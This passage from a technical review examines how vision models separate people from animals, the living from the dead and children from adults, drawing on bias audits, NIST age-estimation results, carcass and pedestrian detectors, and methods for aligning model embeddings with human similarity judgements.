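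Steed and Caliskan tested SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR, and iGPT, which learns by predicting the next pixel in a picture. Both had learned from ImageNet without labels. They ran 15 tests on each model for biases already documented in people or machines. In eight of the tests, at least one model showed a bias significant at the 5% level. Chance is unlikely to explain all eight, since it would produce only one or two such results in 30 comparisons. Both models associated White people with tools and Black people with weapons, with an effect size of 1.38 in SimCLRv2 and 0.86 in iGPT.

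The most general racial test compared how strongly each model associates White and Black faces with pleasant pictures. It found no significant bias in either model, but it used only six faces per group, so it could easily have missed a bias. None of the tests compared people with animals. A model that places Black faces nearer to weapons has learned a harmful association, but it may still represent those faces as clearly human.

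The training task also affects these associations. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, applied 39 tests of this kind to 11 networks that had the same design and were trained on ImageNet without labels. At a strict threshold, the contrastive networks showed between 8 and 12 biases, one clustering network showed two, and a network trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated showed none. Some contrastive networks showed more biases than a supervised one. The researchers suggest that a contrastive loss strengthens chance similarities between pictures, though one non-contrastive network also showed many biases.

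Sirotkin and colleagues found that even networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, appeared to have many biases. They suspected the test pictures, so they shuffled the pixels in the pictures of the groups being compared, which destroyed everything except the overall colours and brightness. Of the 13 social biases they checked, 11 remained. The "pleasant" pictures had brighter pixels than the "unpleasant" ones, just as pictures of light skin have brighter pixels than pictures of dark skin. Some of the apparent prejudice in trained networks could therefore reflect the brightness of the test pictures rather than anything the networks learned about people.

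### Labels or pictures

Labels seem to cause some of the harm, but removing them does not remove all of it. SwAV gave far fewer faces an animal label than a supervised network trained on the same pictures. But it also matched darker-skinned women with other women little better than chance, and label-free networks learned racial associations from the same collection. If someone later names the groups such a network forms, its weak representation of some people could lead to an insulting label.

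Removing people from the training pictures might make this mislabelling more likely. *PASS* (2021) proposes a replacement for ImageNet that contains no humans, for use in label-free training. That would prevent a model from learning stereotypes of people from the photographs. But a network that has never seen a human face has to represent one using features it learned from other things, and apes' faces are among the most similar. The replacement also has no pictures of Black people, and the former Google employees blamed the mislabelling on having too few.

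Better evidence would need to link particular training pictures to particular errors. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) addresses this by auditing a large collection of captioned pictures for biases and tracing how they transfer to models. For models trained without labels, the most useful experiment would vary the number of pictures of each group while keeping the training task and the size of the collection the same.

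Researchers could adapt the search that Goyal and colleagues used for gender by searching a reference collection of people and apes and recording how often a person's nearest neighbour is an ape. Human faces may lie fairly close to apes' faces because the two look alike, so the most important figure would be the difference in this rate between groups of people. Researchers should run the same test on an untrained network, because the similar brightness of dark skin and dark fur could be enough to produce a difference. They could also run it on newer label-free models such as DINOv3, whose training pictures and methods differ enough from SEER's that the rates from 2022 may not apply to them.

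## The living and the dead

A photograph nearly always contains enough information to tell a person from a gorilla, but often not enough to tell a living animal from a dead one, because death doesn't immediately change an animal's shape or fur. A dog asleep on a rug may look almost identical to the same dog an hour after dying there, since a still image doesn't record breathing or warmth.

Other deaths are easy to see, like that of a pigeon crushed on a road. A model trained without labels could therefore learn common signs of death, such as injury, decay or a bird lying on its back, without learning a feature for death itself.

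### When a person counts as dead

For people, the boundary also depends on medicine and law, which mostly use two criteria. Under the circulatory criterion, a person is dead when heartbeat and breathing have stopped and will not return. Under the neurological criterion, usually called brain death, a person is dead when the brain has permanently stopped working, even if a ventilator still supplies oxygen and the heart still beats. Most American states accept either criterion, and for brain death they require the loss of all functions of the entire brain. British doctors test only the brainstem, which controls breathing and is necessary for consciousness.

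Brain death is the disputed case. Critics point out that a brain-dead body on a ventilator can heal wounds and has occasionally sustained a pregnancy for weeks, and that some patients diagnosed as brain-dead still produce hormones under the brain's control. Defenders reply that these patients have permanently lost the capacity for consciousness and the drive to breathe, and that machines maintain only their organs. A patient can be legally dead in one state and alive in another. Doctors in California declared the teenager Jahi McMath brain-dead in 2013, but her family moved her to New Jersey, which allows religious objections to the neurological criterion, and she was legally alive there until 2018. Terri Schiavo met neither criterion for death, so the dispute in her case was about how to treat a living patient.

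A photograph of a brain-dead patient may look just like one of a patient who will recover. If it does, no model could tell from the photographs alone which patient is brain-dead.

### Being alive and seeming alive

People can judge whether something is alive, but their visual systems may not represent this. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues tested this with pictures in which being alive varied separately from the other four dimensions of animacy. They asked 11 people to name things that fitted each combination of the five, such as something that is alive but can't move. Other people rated 300 pictures of these things, and a search program then chose the 128 in which the dimensions were least correlated. The highest correlation between any two dimensions was 0.36, compared with 0.64 for random selections.

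Nineteen people looked at the pictures while the researchers recorded their brain activity, first with electrodes on the scalp and then in a scanner. The participants later arranged the pictures by similarity. The table shows which dimensions helped explain the results.

| Dimension | Similarity judgements | Scalp recordings | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being alive | Yes | No | No |
| Looking like an animal | Yes | Yes, beyond what the others explain | Weakly |
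| Having agency | Yes | Weakly | Yes, in later visual areas |
| Being able to move | Yes | Weakly | Yes, in early and later visual areas |
| Being unpredictable | Yes | Weakly | Yes, in early and later visual areas |

Being alive accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the similarity judgements. When the participants rated how animate each thing was, being alive and having agency mattered most. But being alive explained no significant variation in the brain data. Jozwik and colleagues infer that the visual system doesn't work out whether something is alive, and may instead represent more accessible cues such as looking like an animal. Agency and being alive were still somewhat correlated, though, so some of the effect of being alive may have been attributed to agency.

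If the human visual system represents only the cues, a model trained on photographs alone might well do the same. But the study provides little evidence about death. Its scale for being alive ran from "dead" to "alive", and the lowest-rated pictures included meat and a washing machine, though only the meat had ever been alive. The researchers list organs and food among their kinds of picture, but no corpses. They therefore tested the difference between living and non-living things, which a model could represent well without separating a live sparrow from a dead one.

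One picture showed a person on life support. The similarity judgements grouped this person with fetuses and most of the robots, separately from the other humans. Jozwik and colleagues relate the grouping to agency. The result comes from a single picture, but a model that matched these judgements would group a living patient with robots.

### The same object in a different state

Death is a change of state, which raises the more general question of whether models represent the states of objects at all. Newman, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (2024), using 25,735 frames from instructional videos. The frames show 44 kinds of object in 96 states, such as whole and cut apples. For each frame, a model had to choose among ten descriptions, some of which named the right object in the wrong state.

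CLIP chose a description with the right object for 92% of the frames but the right state for only 61%. There are about two states per object, so a model that recognised every object CLIP did and then guessed the state would be right a little under half the time. When the researchers added more descriptions of the same object in the wrong state, CLIP's accuracy fell to 41%. Cropping the pictures to the object didn't help, so cluttered backgrounds are probably not the main cause of the errors. SigLIP, a newer caption-trained model, reached 79% on a subset of frames that people had checked, but only 57% with the harder descriptions.

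Newman and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of CLIP's embeddings. Descriptions of the same object in different states clustered together. In their published image example, bacon, the two states did not separate clearly, and cropping a picture moved its embedding more than a change of state did. Such maps compress hundreds of numbers into two and can hide a distinction that a linear probe would find. CLIP's embedding may therefore still encode the bacon's state, but less strongly than other features of the image.

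The study didn't test death, and all its models learned from language. Some of the failure seems to come from the text embeddings, which a label-free model doesn't have. Death is an irreversible physical change, like those the researchers chose, but slicing an apple changes its appearance at once, whereas an animal that has just died may look the same as before. Dead animals do often lie in unusual positions or places, though, which a model could detect. At most, the result suggests that a dead robin's embedding will probably be closer to those of live robins than to that of a dead squirrel. Many people would group the animals that way too, so this alone would not be an error.

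### Finding dead animals on farms

Farmers need to find dead animals quickly because carcasses spread disease, so several research groups have built detectors. Every group trained its detector on pictures in which people had marked the dead animals. The table shows the share of dead animals that three of these detectors found in tests.

| System | Animals | Images | Dead animals found |
|---|---|---|---|
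| Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Images of Dead Chickens with a Chicken Removal System* | Broiler chickens | Colour | 100% |
| Luo, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Dead Laying Hens Detection Using TIR-NIR-Depth Images* | Caged hens | Near-infrared | 98.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | Caged hens | Near-infrared and depth | 99.0% |
| Han, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LIVEMOS-G* | Rabbits | Near-infrared | 88.2% |
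| Han and colleagues | Rabbits | Thermal | 94.3% |
| Han and colleagues | Rabbits | Near-infrared and thermal | 96.7% |

These figures are probably too optimistic. Liu and colleagues used only 40 test pictures, 20 of dead chickens and 20 of healthy ones. With 20 successes out of 20, the true rate of missed birds could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The other two groups had more pictures, but only 81 dead hens and 134 dead rabbits, each photographed many times. Both groups split their pictures at random into training and test sets, so many of the dead animals in the test pictures probably also appeared in the training pictures. Han and colleagues also ran their system in a working rabbit house for about a week but don't report error rates for that trial.

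The chicken detector made one mistake, classifying a healthy bird as dead. Liu and colleagues explain that a healthy chicken sitting or lying down is shaped much like a dead one. Even one error in 20 would matter on a farm, where living birds vastly outnumber dead ones. The poultry house in their field trial held about 18,000 chickens, and they describe a daily loss of up to one in 2,000, or nine birds, as reasonable. If the detector examined every bird once and misclassified 5% of the living ones, it would flag about 900 living birds along with the nine dead ones. The true rate could be much lower or higher, since a single error is hardly enough to estimate it.

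The detector controls a robot that sweeps dead chickens onto a conveyor belt and into a closed box. Most healthy birds would presumably get up and walk away as the robot approached. A bird too lame or ill to stand might not, and it is also the living bird most likely to look dead. The robot's slow approach could test whether a bird is alive, but only if the software waited for a response and did not treat stillness as proof of death.

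A thermal camera can detect the drop in temperature after death, but bodies take time to cool. Luo and colleagues found that thermal images alone gave the worst results for hens. The detector missed some dead birds, perhaps because they were still nearly as warm as the living ones, and mistook the cool tails of live hens for dead birds. For rabbits, thermal images worked better than near-infrared ones, and combining the two worked best. Differences in how long the animals had been dead could explain some of the disagreement, but neither group reports this.

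### How long after death

An iris scanner that unlocks a device should reject a dead owner's eye, so Trokielewicz (2018), in *Presentation Attack Detection for Cadaver Iris*, trained a network to tell living irises from dead ones in near-infrared images. The network was more accurate the longer the person had been dead. When all the dead eyes in the test had been photographed at least 16 hours after death, it could detect every one while wrongly rejecting about 1% of living eyes. The network evidently detects changes that follow death, and these are weakest in the first hours, when a mistake about whether someone is alive matters most.

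The purpose of such a system also determines which things it groups together. *Beyond Mortality* (2026) describes a later detector that its developers adapted from a network for detecting paper printouts, cosmetic contact lenses and artificial eyes. A dead eye and a printed one both count as fakes when the purpose is to secure a lock, but a doctor or a relative would not put them in the same category.

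Plants raise a similar problem. DeepForest's *cropmodel deadtrees* classifies trees in aerial photographs as alive or dead, and its developers labelled 6,342 pictures by hand to train it. They describe the target as trees that "appear dead", which is all anyone can label from a photograph. A living tree that has lost its leaves for the winter might appear dead too.

A detector needs labels even if its embedding already separates the living from the dead, so none of these studies shows that a model trained without labels would fail to separate them.

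### Searching for dead birds

The largest source of relevant pictures is iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post photographs of wild organisms. Observers can mark an animal as alive or dead, but many don't. As a reply in the forum thread *Way to filter out dead animal observations?* points out, the site's filter finds only marked observations. Another thread, *"Gravediggers" annotation tips*, collects ways to find unmarked dead animals among the far more numerous living ones.

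In *INQUIRE-Search*, Vendrow, Chae and colleagues (2025) used SigLIP to search the site's pictures by description. They searched for "dead bird" in an area around Boston and inspected the first 1,000 results, of which 545 showed separate, verifiable bird deaths. The site's own filter found 295 and a keyword search found 46. SigLIP must therefore represent some visible signs of death in a form it can match to the words "dead bird".

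The 545 does not measure accuracy. Nobody knows how many dead birds the search missed, and the researchers rejected duplicates and pictures of single body parts as well as living birds, so not all of the other 455 results were mistakes about death. A search also returns the best matches first, which probably favours obvious cases. The researchers did not test whether SigLIP confuses sleeping birds with dead ones. Subtler biological states seem to be harder to find. *INQUIRE* (2024), a benchmark for searching five million iNaturalist pictures, reports that caption-trained models did worst on descriptions of life cycle and development, such as a cicada shedding its outer skeleton.

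### Sleeping and stuffed animals

No one seems to have compared how people and models trained without labels group living and dead animals. A good test would include sleeping animals, which can look dead, and taxidermied ones, which can look alive. They would help show whether the groups depend on being alive or on looking alive, much as animal-shaped objects help show whether groups depend on being an animal or on looking like one.

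| Fox | Alive | Looks awake |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Yes | Yes |
| Asleep | Yes | No |
| Recently dead | No | No |
| Taxidermied | No | Yes |

Researchers could build two idealised tables of distances from these columns, one grouping the foxes by whether they are alive and the other by whether they look awake. With ten pictures of each kind, the two tables would correlate at only −0.03, so matching one would not make a model match the other. RSA would then show which distinction influences the model's embedding more.

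The researchers could also train a linear probe to distinguish pictures of awake foxes from pictures of dead ones, then test it on sleeping and stuffed foxes. If it classified the sleeping foxes as dead and the stuffed ones as alive, it would have learned posture. Pictures of the same individual should never appear in both the training and test sets, a precaution the hen and rabbit studies seem to have lacked.

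Backgrounds would need as much care as the animals. Stuffed foxes stand in museums and dead ones lie beside roads, so a model could sort the pictures by background alone. Repeating the tests with the animal painted out would reveal this. iNaturalist could supply many of the photographs, but the labels should come from someone who checked the animal in person, since someone who sees only the picture may make the same mistake as the model.

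A comparison with humans should measure both how people group the pictures by similarity and whether they think each animal is alive. If people who see only the photographs also mistake sleeping foxes for dead ones, a model that does the same agrees with them, though both are wrong. Short video clips of the same animals would show whether the missing information is movement. A person watching for ten seconds could often see a sleeping fox breathe, but a model that embeds each frame separately might still miss the breathing.

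The comparison should include a label-free model, a label-trained network of the same design trained on the same pictures, and a caption-trained model such as SigLIP. Only comparing the first two would isolate the effect of labels. Ordinary species labels might make the result worse, because they reward a network for ignoring whether a fox is alive.

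## Children and adults

A face changes gradually with age, but the law usually separates children from adults at one birthday, and a photograph can't show whether someone has reached it. Lawmakers use birthdays because officials can check them and the same rule then applies to everyone, even though some people mature sooner than others.

Lawmakers also set different age limits for different purposes. The minimum age for buying alcohol is 18 in the United Kingdom and 21 in most of the United States.

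A child's face shows age less precisely as the child gets older. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on age-estimation software, with results up to August 2025. On visa photographs taken in Mexico, an algorithm from the company Regula was off by an average of about half a year for one-year-olds, one year for nine-year-olds and 2.2 years for 17-year-olds.

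Drivers need a different category of "child" from the one the law uses. They slow down near a child because a small body is hard to see and because the child may run into the road, and neither reason depends on the child's exact age. A model that learned only from photographs could therefore learn the category that matters for road safety but not the legal one.

### Age in label-free embeddings

There is little direct evidence about how label-free models represent age. Goyal and colleagues audited SEER using query faces from people aged 18 to 85, so they could not test the boundary between children and adults. Their companion study grouped people in everyday scenes by apparent age, but it counted harmful labels and did not measure whether the models separated children from adults.

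The closest probe result comes from CLIP, which learned from captions that can include words such as "child". The linear probe that Radford and colleagues trained on CLIP's features classified about 64% of the White faces in FairFace correctly by age band, far fewer than it classified correctly by race. One of the bands runs from 10 to 19, so even a perfect score would not show whether the features separate a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

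SimCLR's training task probably preserves some signs of age better than others. Cropping and resizing remove information about a person's size, often including the surroundings that would reveal it, and blurring hides fine wrinkles. The proportions of a face remain visible after these changes. A label-free model might therefore separate toddlers from adults well but barely distinguish people just under 18 from those just over it.

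A linear probe could test whether such a model has its own boundary between children and adults. Researchers could train the probe to separate the faces of 5-year-olds from those of 35-year-olds, then find the age at which it starts to classify faces as adult. If the embedding represented age evenly, that age would be about 20, and it would rise to about 25 if the researchers replaced the 35-year-olds with 45-year-olds. The boundary would then be a result of the ages they chose. If the age stayed near 14 whichever adults they used, that would suggest that the model itself represents a change around puberty.

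### Choosing a pass mark

Shops that sell alcohol in Britain often ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age, although the legal age to buy it is 18. Age-estimation software can apply the same policy, which NIST calls Challenge-25. Anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older passes, and everyone else has to prove their age another way.

The effect of the pass mark depends on the size of the software's errors. Suppose that they follow a normal distribution centred on the true age, with a mean absolute error of three years. The standard deviation σ is then 3 × √(π/2), or about 3.76 years. For someone of true age *a* and a pass mark *T*, the probability of passing is

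$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T-a}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For a 16-year-old and a pass mark of 18, (18 − 16)/3.76 is 0.53, and 30% of the distribution lies above that.

| True age | Passes at a mark of 18 | Passes at a mark of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 17 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 18 | 50% | 3% |
| 21 | 79% | 14% |
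| 25 | 97% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 91% |

Raising the pass mark to 25 stops nearly all the 16-year-olds, but it also excludes 86% of 21-year-olds, who are legally adults. Changing the pass mark reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires more accurate age estimates or a different kind of evidence.

### What NIST found

Developers train age estimators on photographs of people whose ages they know, so these systems learn from labels. NIST's results up to August 2025 cover 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24 photographed in US immigration offices, the mean absolute error ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. On a collection of visa photographs that NIST also used in 2014, the best mean error had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1 by the first edition of NIST's report.

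Hanaoka and colleagues warn that mean error is the wrong measure for an age check because it doesn't show how often the software greatly overestimates someone's age. So they also measured what share of 17-year-olds would pass Challenge-25. The lowest share was 1.9%, for an algorithm from Idemia. The median algorithm passed 7.8%, and the worst passed 52%.

Regula's algorithm shows why the warning matters. Its mean error on these photographs was 2.2 years for young adults. If its errors were normally distributed with that mean size, about 0.3% of people aged 17 and a half would pass, but in the test 2.4% of 17-year-olds did. Part of the difference may come from NIST giving equal weight to each combination of sex and region of birth when it averaged the pass rates. Large overestimates are probably also more common than a normal distribution implies.

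At the same pass mark, Regula's algorithm refused 12.6% of adults when NIST gave every age from 18 to 71 equal weight. Young adults probably account for most of these refusals, because the seven ages from 18 to 24 make up 13% of that range.

The errors also differ between groups. NIST uses region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. The table shows, for five of the algorithms, the percentage of 17-year-olds who would pass Challenge-25.

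| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, East Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, East Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Regula 000 | 7 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Yoti 003 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 8 | 26 | 14 | 12 | 37 | 6 |

Most algorithms passed more girls than boys, though Neurotechnology's did the reverse for East Africans and East Asians. The figures for East African girls have margins of error of two to four percentage points, so the gap between 17% and 1.4% for Innovatrics is far too large to be due to chance. A law meant to protect every 17-year-old equally would protect some groups much less than others if it were enforced with this software.

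Poor photographs make some algorithms much worse. Yoti's algorithm passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 in the immigration-office photographs but 19.7% in webcam pictures from border crossings. Idemia's passed 0.9% and 1.3%. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom may be closer in quality to the webcam pictures.

Newer algorithms have narrowed some of these gaps. *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* (Biometric Update) reports that in February 2026 an algorithm from ROC had the lowest mean error for South Asian women, at 2.5 years. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (Biometric Update) reports that in May 2026 both mean errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest entries. The lowest false positive rate for Challenge-25 at that time was 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 percentage points. The article doesn't give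 the ages behind that rate, so it may not be comparable with the earlier figures for 17-year-olds. According to Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, the ranking of algorithms changes with the ages, groups, image resolution and pass mark that matter to the user.

NIST's main tests use one photograph per decision, whereas a real user who fails may try again. To see how much estimates vary, NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, most of them taken on successive days. The estimates changed by one to three years on average from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm. If errors were independent, three attempts at a pass mark of 18 would let through about 65% of 16-year-olds, instead of the 30% who pass on one attempt. But an algorithm's errors for the same person are partly stable. The first six algorithms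 that NIST tested nearly always overestimated Kalina's age. A teenager whose age the software overestimates may therefore pass every time, and extra attempts would help others less than if errors were independent.

We can infer more about label-free models from these results than from most results for models trained with labels. The estimators learned from recorded ages, the most relevant labels available, and the best of them still make errors of about two years. A label-free model would learn from similar photographs with less guidance, so it is unlikely to place the legal boundary more accurately.

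### Age checks in use

Roblox, an online games platform popular with children, uses software that estimates a user's age bracket from a face scan. *Roblox Rolls Out Facial Age Verification for Young Users* (Abrahamson, 2026) describes new checks and safety controls that arrived in June 2026, while the company faced lawsuits and investigations over allegations that the platform had exposed children to predators. *Roblox rolls out its new age-gated account tiers globally* (Bonk, 2026) reports that accounts with permissions that vary by age became available worldwide the same month.

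CaraComp's *Roblox Age Verification Face* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-recognition software, relays reports that Roblox's age checks put both adults and minors in the wrong brackets and that verified accounts sold for about $4. These reports don't establish how often the estimates are wrong. Some of the failures also have little to do with estimation. Roblox acknowledged in January 2026 that some parents had completed the scan for their children, which put the children in the group for people aged 21 and over. A perfect estimator would have given the same result, since the scanned face was an adult's, and it wouldn't prevent someone from selling an account after passing the check.

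In August 2026, Australia's online safety regulator found that Roblox still allowed adults to contact children, and the company promised changes (Moon, 2026, *Roblox vows to make changes*). The finding covers the whole platform, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from wrong age estimates.

Roblox also has a harder problem than a shop selling alcohol. A shop can raise the estimated age it requires, because mistaking an adult for a child only causes inconvenience. Roblox can't safely err in that direction, because it uses age brackets to limit who can chat with whom, and an adult mistaken for a child could be allowed to talk to children.

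In the earlier example, with a mean error of three years, a pass mark of 25 keeps all but 0.8% of 16-year-olds out of the adult group. By the same calculation, keeping all but 0.8% of 21-year-olds out of the children's group means admitting only people with an estimated age under 12. Everyone with an estimated age between 12 and 25 would need another form of proof, including most teenagers and about 85% of 16-year-olds.

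ChatGPT's age prediction, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, estimates whether a user is under 18 mainly from evidence other than faces, such as the age of the account, the hours when it is active and the age the user has stated. When the system is uncertain, it applies the settings for minors. This default reduces the number of children who get adult settings but restricts more adults, who can restore full access by verifying their age with a selfie. Behaviour doesn't establish a user's age either, because a parent or teacher may also ask for help with school algebra in the afternoon.

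### Children that pedestrian detectors miss

For a driverless car, the dangerous mistake is failing to notice a child at all. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight published pedestrian detectors on street photographs from four collections. Judging by appearance, two annotators marked 19,524 of the people as adults and 591 as children. A tall 16-year-old may therefore count as an adult, but this matters less for detecting pedestrians than for enforcing an age limit.

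A detector counted as finding a person if the area shared by its box and the correct box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered. The table shows the percentage of people each detector missed.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 30.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
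| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 16.9 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 12.7 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 13.0 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 16.6 |
| Average | 23.75 | 43.89 | 20.14 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection, so a single unusual set of photographs can't explain it. A detector with a smaller difference can still miss more children. CSP had the smallest difference but missed half the children, whereas Faster R-CNN missed about a quarter.

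The average difference was 22.5 percentage points by day and 25.5 at night. Judging by the percentages, the night figures are based on only 71 children. With so few, a single detector's miss rate has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so the larger difference at night could be due to chance.

The miss rates do not translate directly into collisions, because they come from research models working on single photographs. A car's cameras capture a person in many successive frames, and the car may also have lidar. But a child who steps out from behind a parked van may be visible in only a few frames.

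### Does body size explain the difference?

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they are small. They show that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes in the photographs. This is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of other differences between children and adults.

Size probably accounts for some of the difference. A smaller figure covers fewer pixels, so a detector has less information to use. The scoring rule is also stricter for small boxes. If a detector places a 40-pixel-wide box 7 pixels too far to the left, its overlap with the true box is 0.70, which counts as a success. For a 20-pixel-wide box, the same error reduces the overlap to 0.48, which counts as a miss. The detector may therefore have found some of the "missed" children but located them imprecisely.

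The results for Faster R-CNN suggest that size explains only part of the difference between children and adults. If only size mattered, the detector would miss adults who appear as small as the children 26.1% of the time, the same rate as for children. It missed 5.2% of all adults, so at most a fifth of them could appear that small (5.2/26.1 = 0.20). The actual share may be higher, because street photographs contain plenty of distant adults, and a 1.75-metre adult at 29 metres looks as tall as a 1.2-metre child at 20 metres. If it is higher, something besides size must contribute.

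One possible explanation is that the detectors' training data, like these photographs, may have included few children. Only 2.9% of the labelled people in the photographs are children. Another possible explanation is that young children often walk close to an adult. To avoid counting the same person twice, many detectors discard a box that overlaps heavily with one that has a higher confidence score, and this could remove a child who is holding a parent's hand.

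A better test would compare children and adults whose bounding boxes are the same height. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used a similar check to study how posture, rather than age, affects detection. It divided about 195,000 pedestrians into two groups at a height of 110 pixels, then repeated the analysis on the taller group alone. The same method would work with labels for children and adults. Detecting pedestrians who are taller in the image is also more urgent, because they are usually closer to the car.

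If the car is more likely to miss a child than an adult because children are smaller, sharper cameras would help, and so would training on enlarged images of distant people. If the cause is that children are rare in the training data, developers need more pictures of them.

Developers train all eight detectors on labelled images, in which people have drawn boxes around pedestrians. The label "pedestrian" covers both children and adults, so the detectors' error is failing to recognise some children as people, not confusing children with adults. Training without labels might not prevent this, since children would be just as small and could be just as rare in the photographs. Researchers could test this by cropping children and adults of equal pixel height from street scenes and comparing how often their nearest neighbours in an embedding learned without labels are people rather than bollards,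 bins or other small upright objects.

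## Training that moves a model's boundaries

A developer who finds that a model groups small children with bollards, or lizards with leaves, can try to retrain it. Several methods bring a model's categories closer to human ones, and they differ in what people have to supply.

| Method | What people supply | How it enters training | Closest test of a morally loaded boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse labels | A few broad classes | The network predicts each picture's class | Typical animals and objects |
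| Similarity judgements | Choices of the odd one out | The network's distances have to predict the choices | Typical living and non-living things |
| Captions | Descriptions of pictures | The network matches pictures with descriptions | Animal-shaped objects; non-human labels for faces |
| Chosen boundary cases | A decision about each doubtful case | The network predicts the decision | Animal-shaped objects |

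### Eight broad classes

Coarse labels need the least human work. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) sorted ImageNet's 1,000 categories into eight classes by whether the thing is natural or manufactured, whether it fits in a hand, and whether it belongs indoors or outdoors. A language model answered these three questions from the category names, and they checked and edited its answers. The researchers trained a network similar to AlexNet to predict the eight classes, and trained another in the same way on the original 1,000 categories.

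The two networks matched activity in human visual cortex about equally well, but the eight-class network better matched human similarity judgements of the THINGS objects. It did so even though each of its labels carries three bits of information, compared with about ten for a label from 1,000 categories. A likely reason is that training on fine labels rewards a network for telling breeds of dog apart but not for placing dogs nearer to bears than to sofas.

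Mehta and Bonner also derived classes automatically. They found the three directions along which a trained model's embeddings vary most and split the pictures at the median of each, which again gives eight classes. Classes from CLIP's embeddings worked slightly better than the handcrafted ones. The network trained on them agreed with human similarity judgements better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. Training on coarse labels from CLIP with only 10,000 pictures, about 1% of the training set, produced better agreement than training on 1,000 categories with all the pictures. Coarse classes based on raw pixels, however, did badly.

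Classes derived from DINOv3, which is trained without labels, gave broadly similar results to classes derived from CLIP. This suggests that DINOv3's embedding already contains useful broad divisions but gives them too little weight.

Living things gained more from coarse training than any other group of objects, which is encouraging for the boundary between animals and objects. But the three handcrafted questions don't separate animals from plants. A snail and a mushroom, for example, are both natural, small and usually outdoors. Every picture in an ImageNet category gets the same coarse label, so a dead fish gets the same label as a live one.

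### Learning from similarity judgements

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained models on the odd-one-out choices themselves. Those choices cover few pictures and collecting more is expensive, so the researchers first built a teacher model to imitate them. They fitted a linear transformation that made the similarities in SigLIP, a caption-trained model, predict people's choices. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Because people disagree with one another, no model could exceed about 66.7%.

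The researchers then sorted ImageNet's pictures into 500 clusters using the teacher's embeddings and drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher gave the probability that pictures *a* and *b* are the most similar pair:

$$p(a,b) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab}/\tau)}{\sum_{\text{pairs}} \exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Here *S* is the similarity of two embeddings, the sum covers the three possible pairs, and τ is a temperature, as in SimCLR's loss. The researchers trained other models, the students, to give the same probabilities. The loss is

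$$L = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p_{\text{teacher}} \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

along with a penalty for moving the student's weights far from their original values.

For example, suppose a student gives a lizard and a leaf a similarity of 2, the lizard and a snake 1, and the snake and the leaf 0. With τ at 1, the pairs' probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the teacher gives the lizard and snake 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.1 each, the loss is 0.77, and training reduces it by moving the lizard towards the snake. Similarly, a network trained on ImageNet labels had placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after retraining it placed them near other animals.

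To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, agreement with the majority choice rose from 36.1% to 65.7% for the label-trained network and from 57.4% to 68.6% for the label-free DINOv2. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. Gains were smaller when all three pictures came from one category. DINOv2 improved from 57.7% to about 62%, and the original DINO stayed at 62.9%.

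Retraining also made the models' uncertainty match people's more closely. For broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards. This could be useful at a morally important boundary, because a system could pass the cases it is uncertain about to a person. It is unknown whether the system would become more uncertain when shown a mannequin or a sleeping fox.

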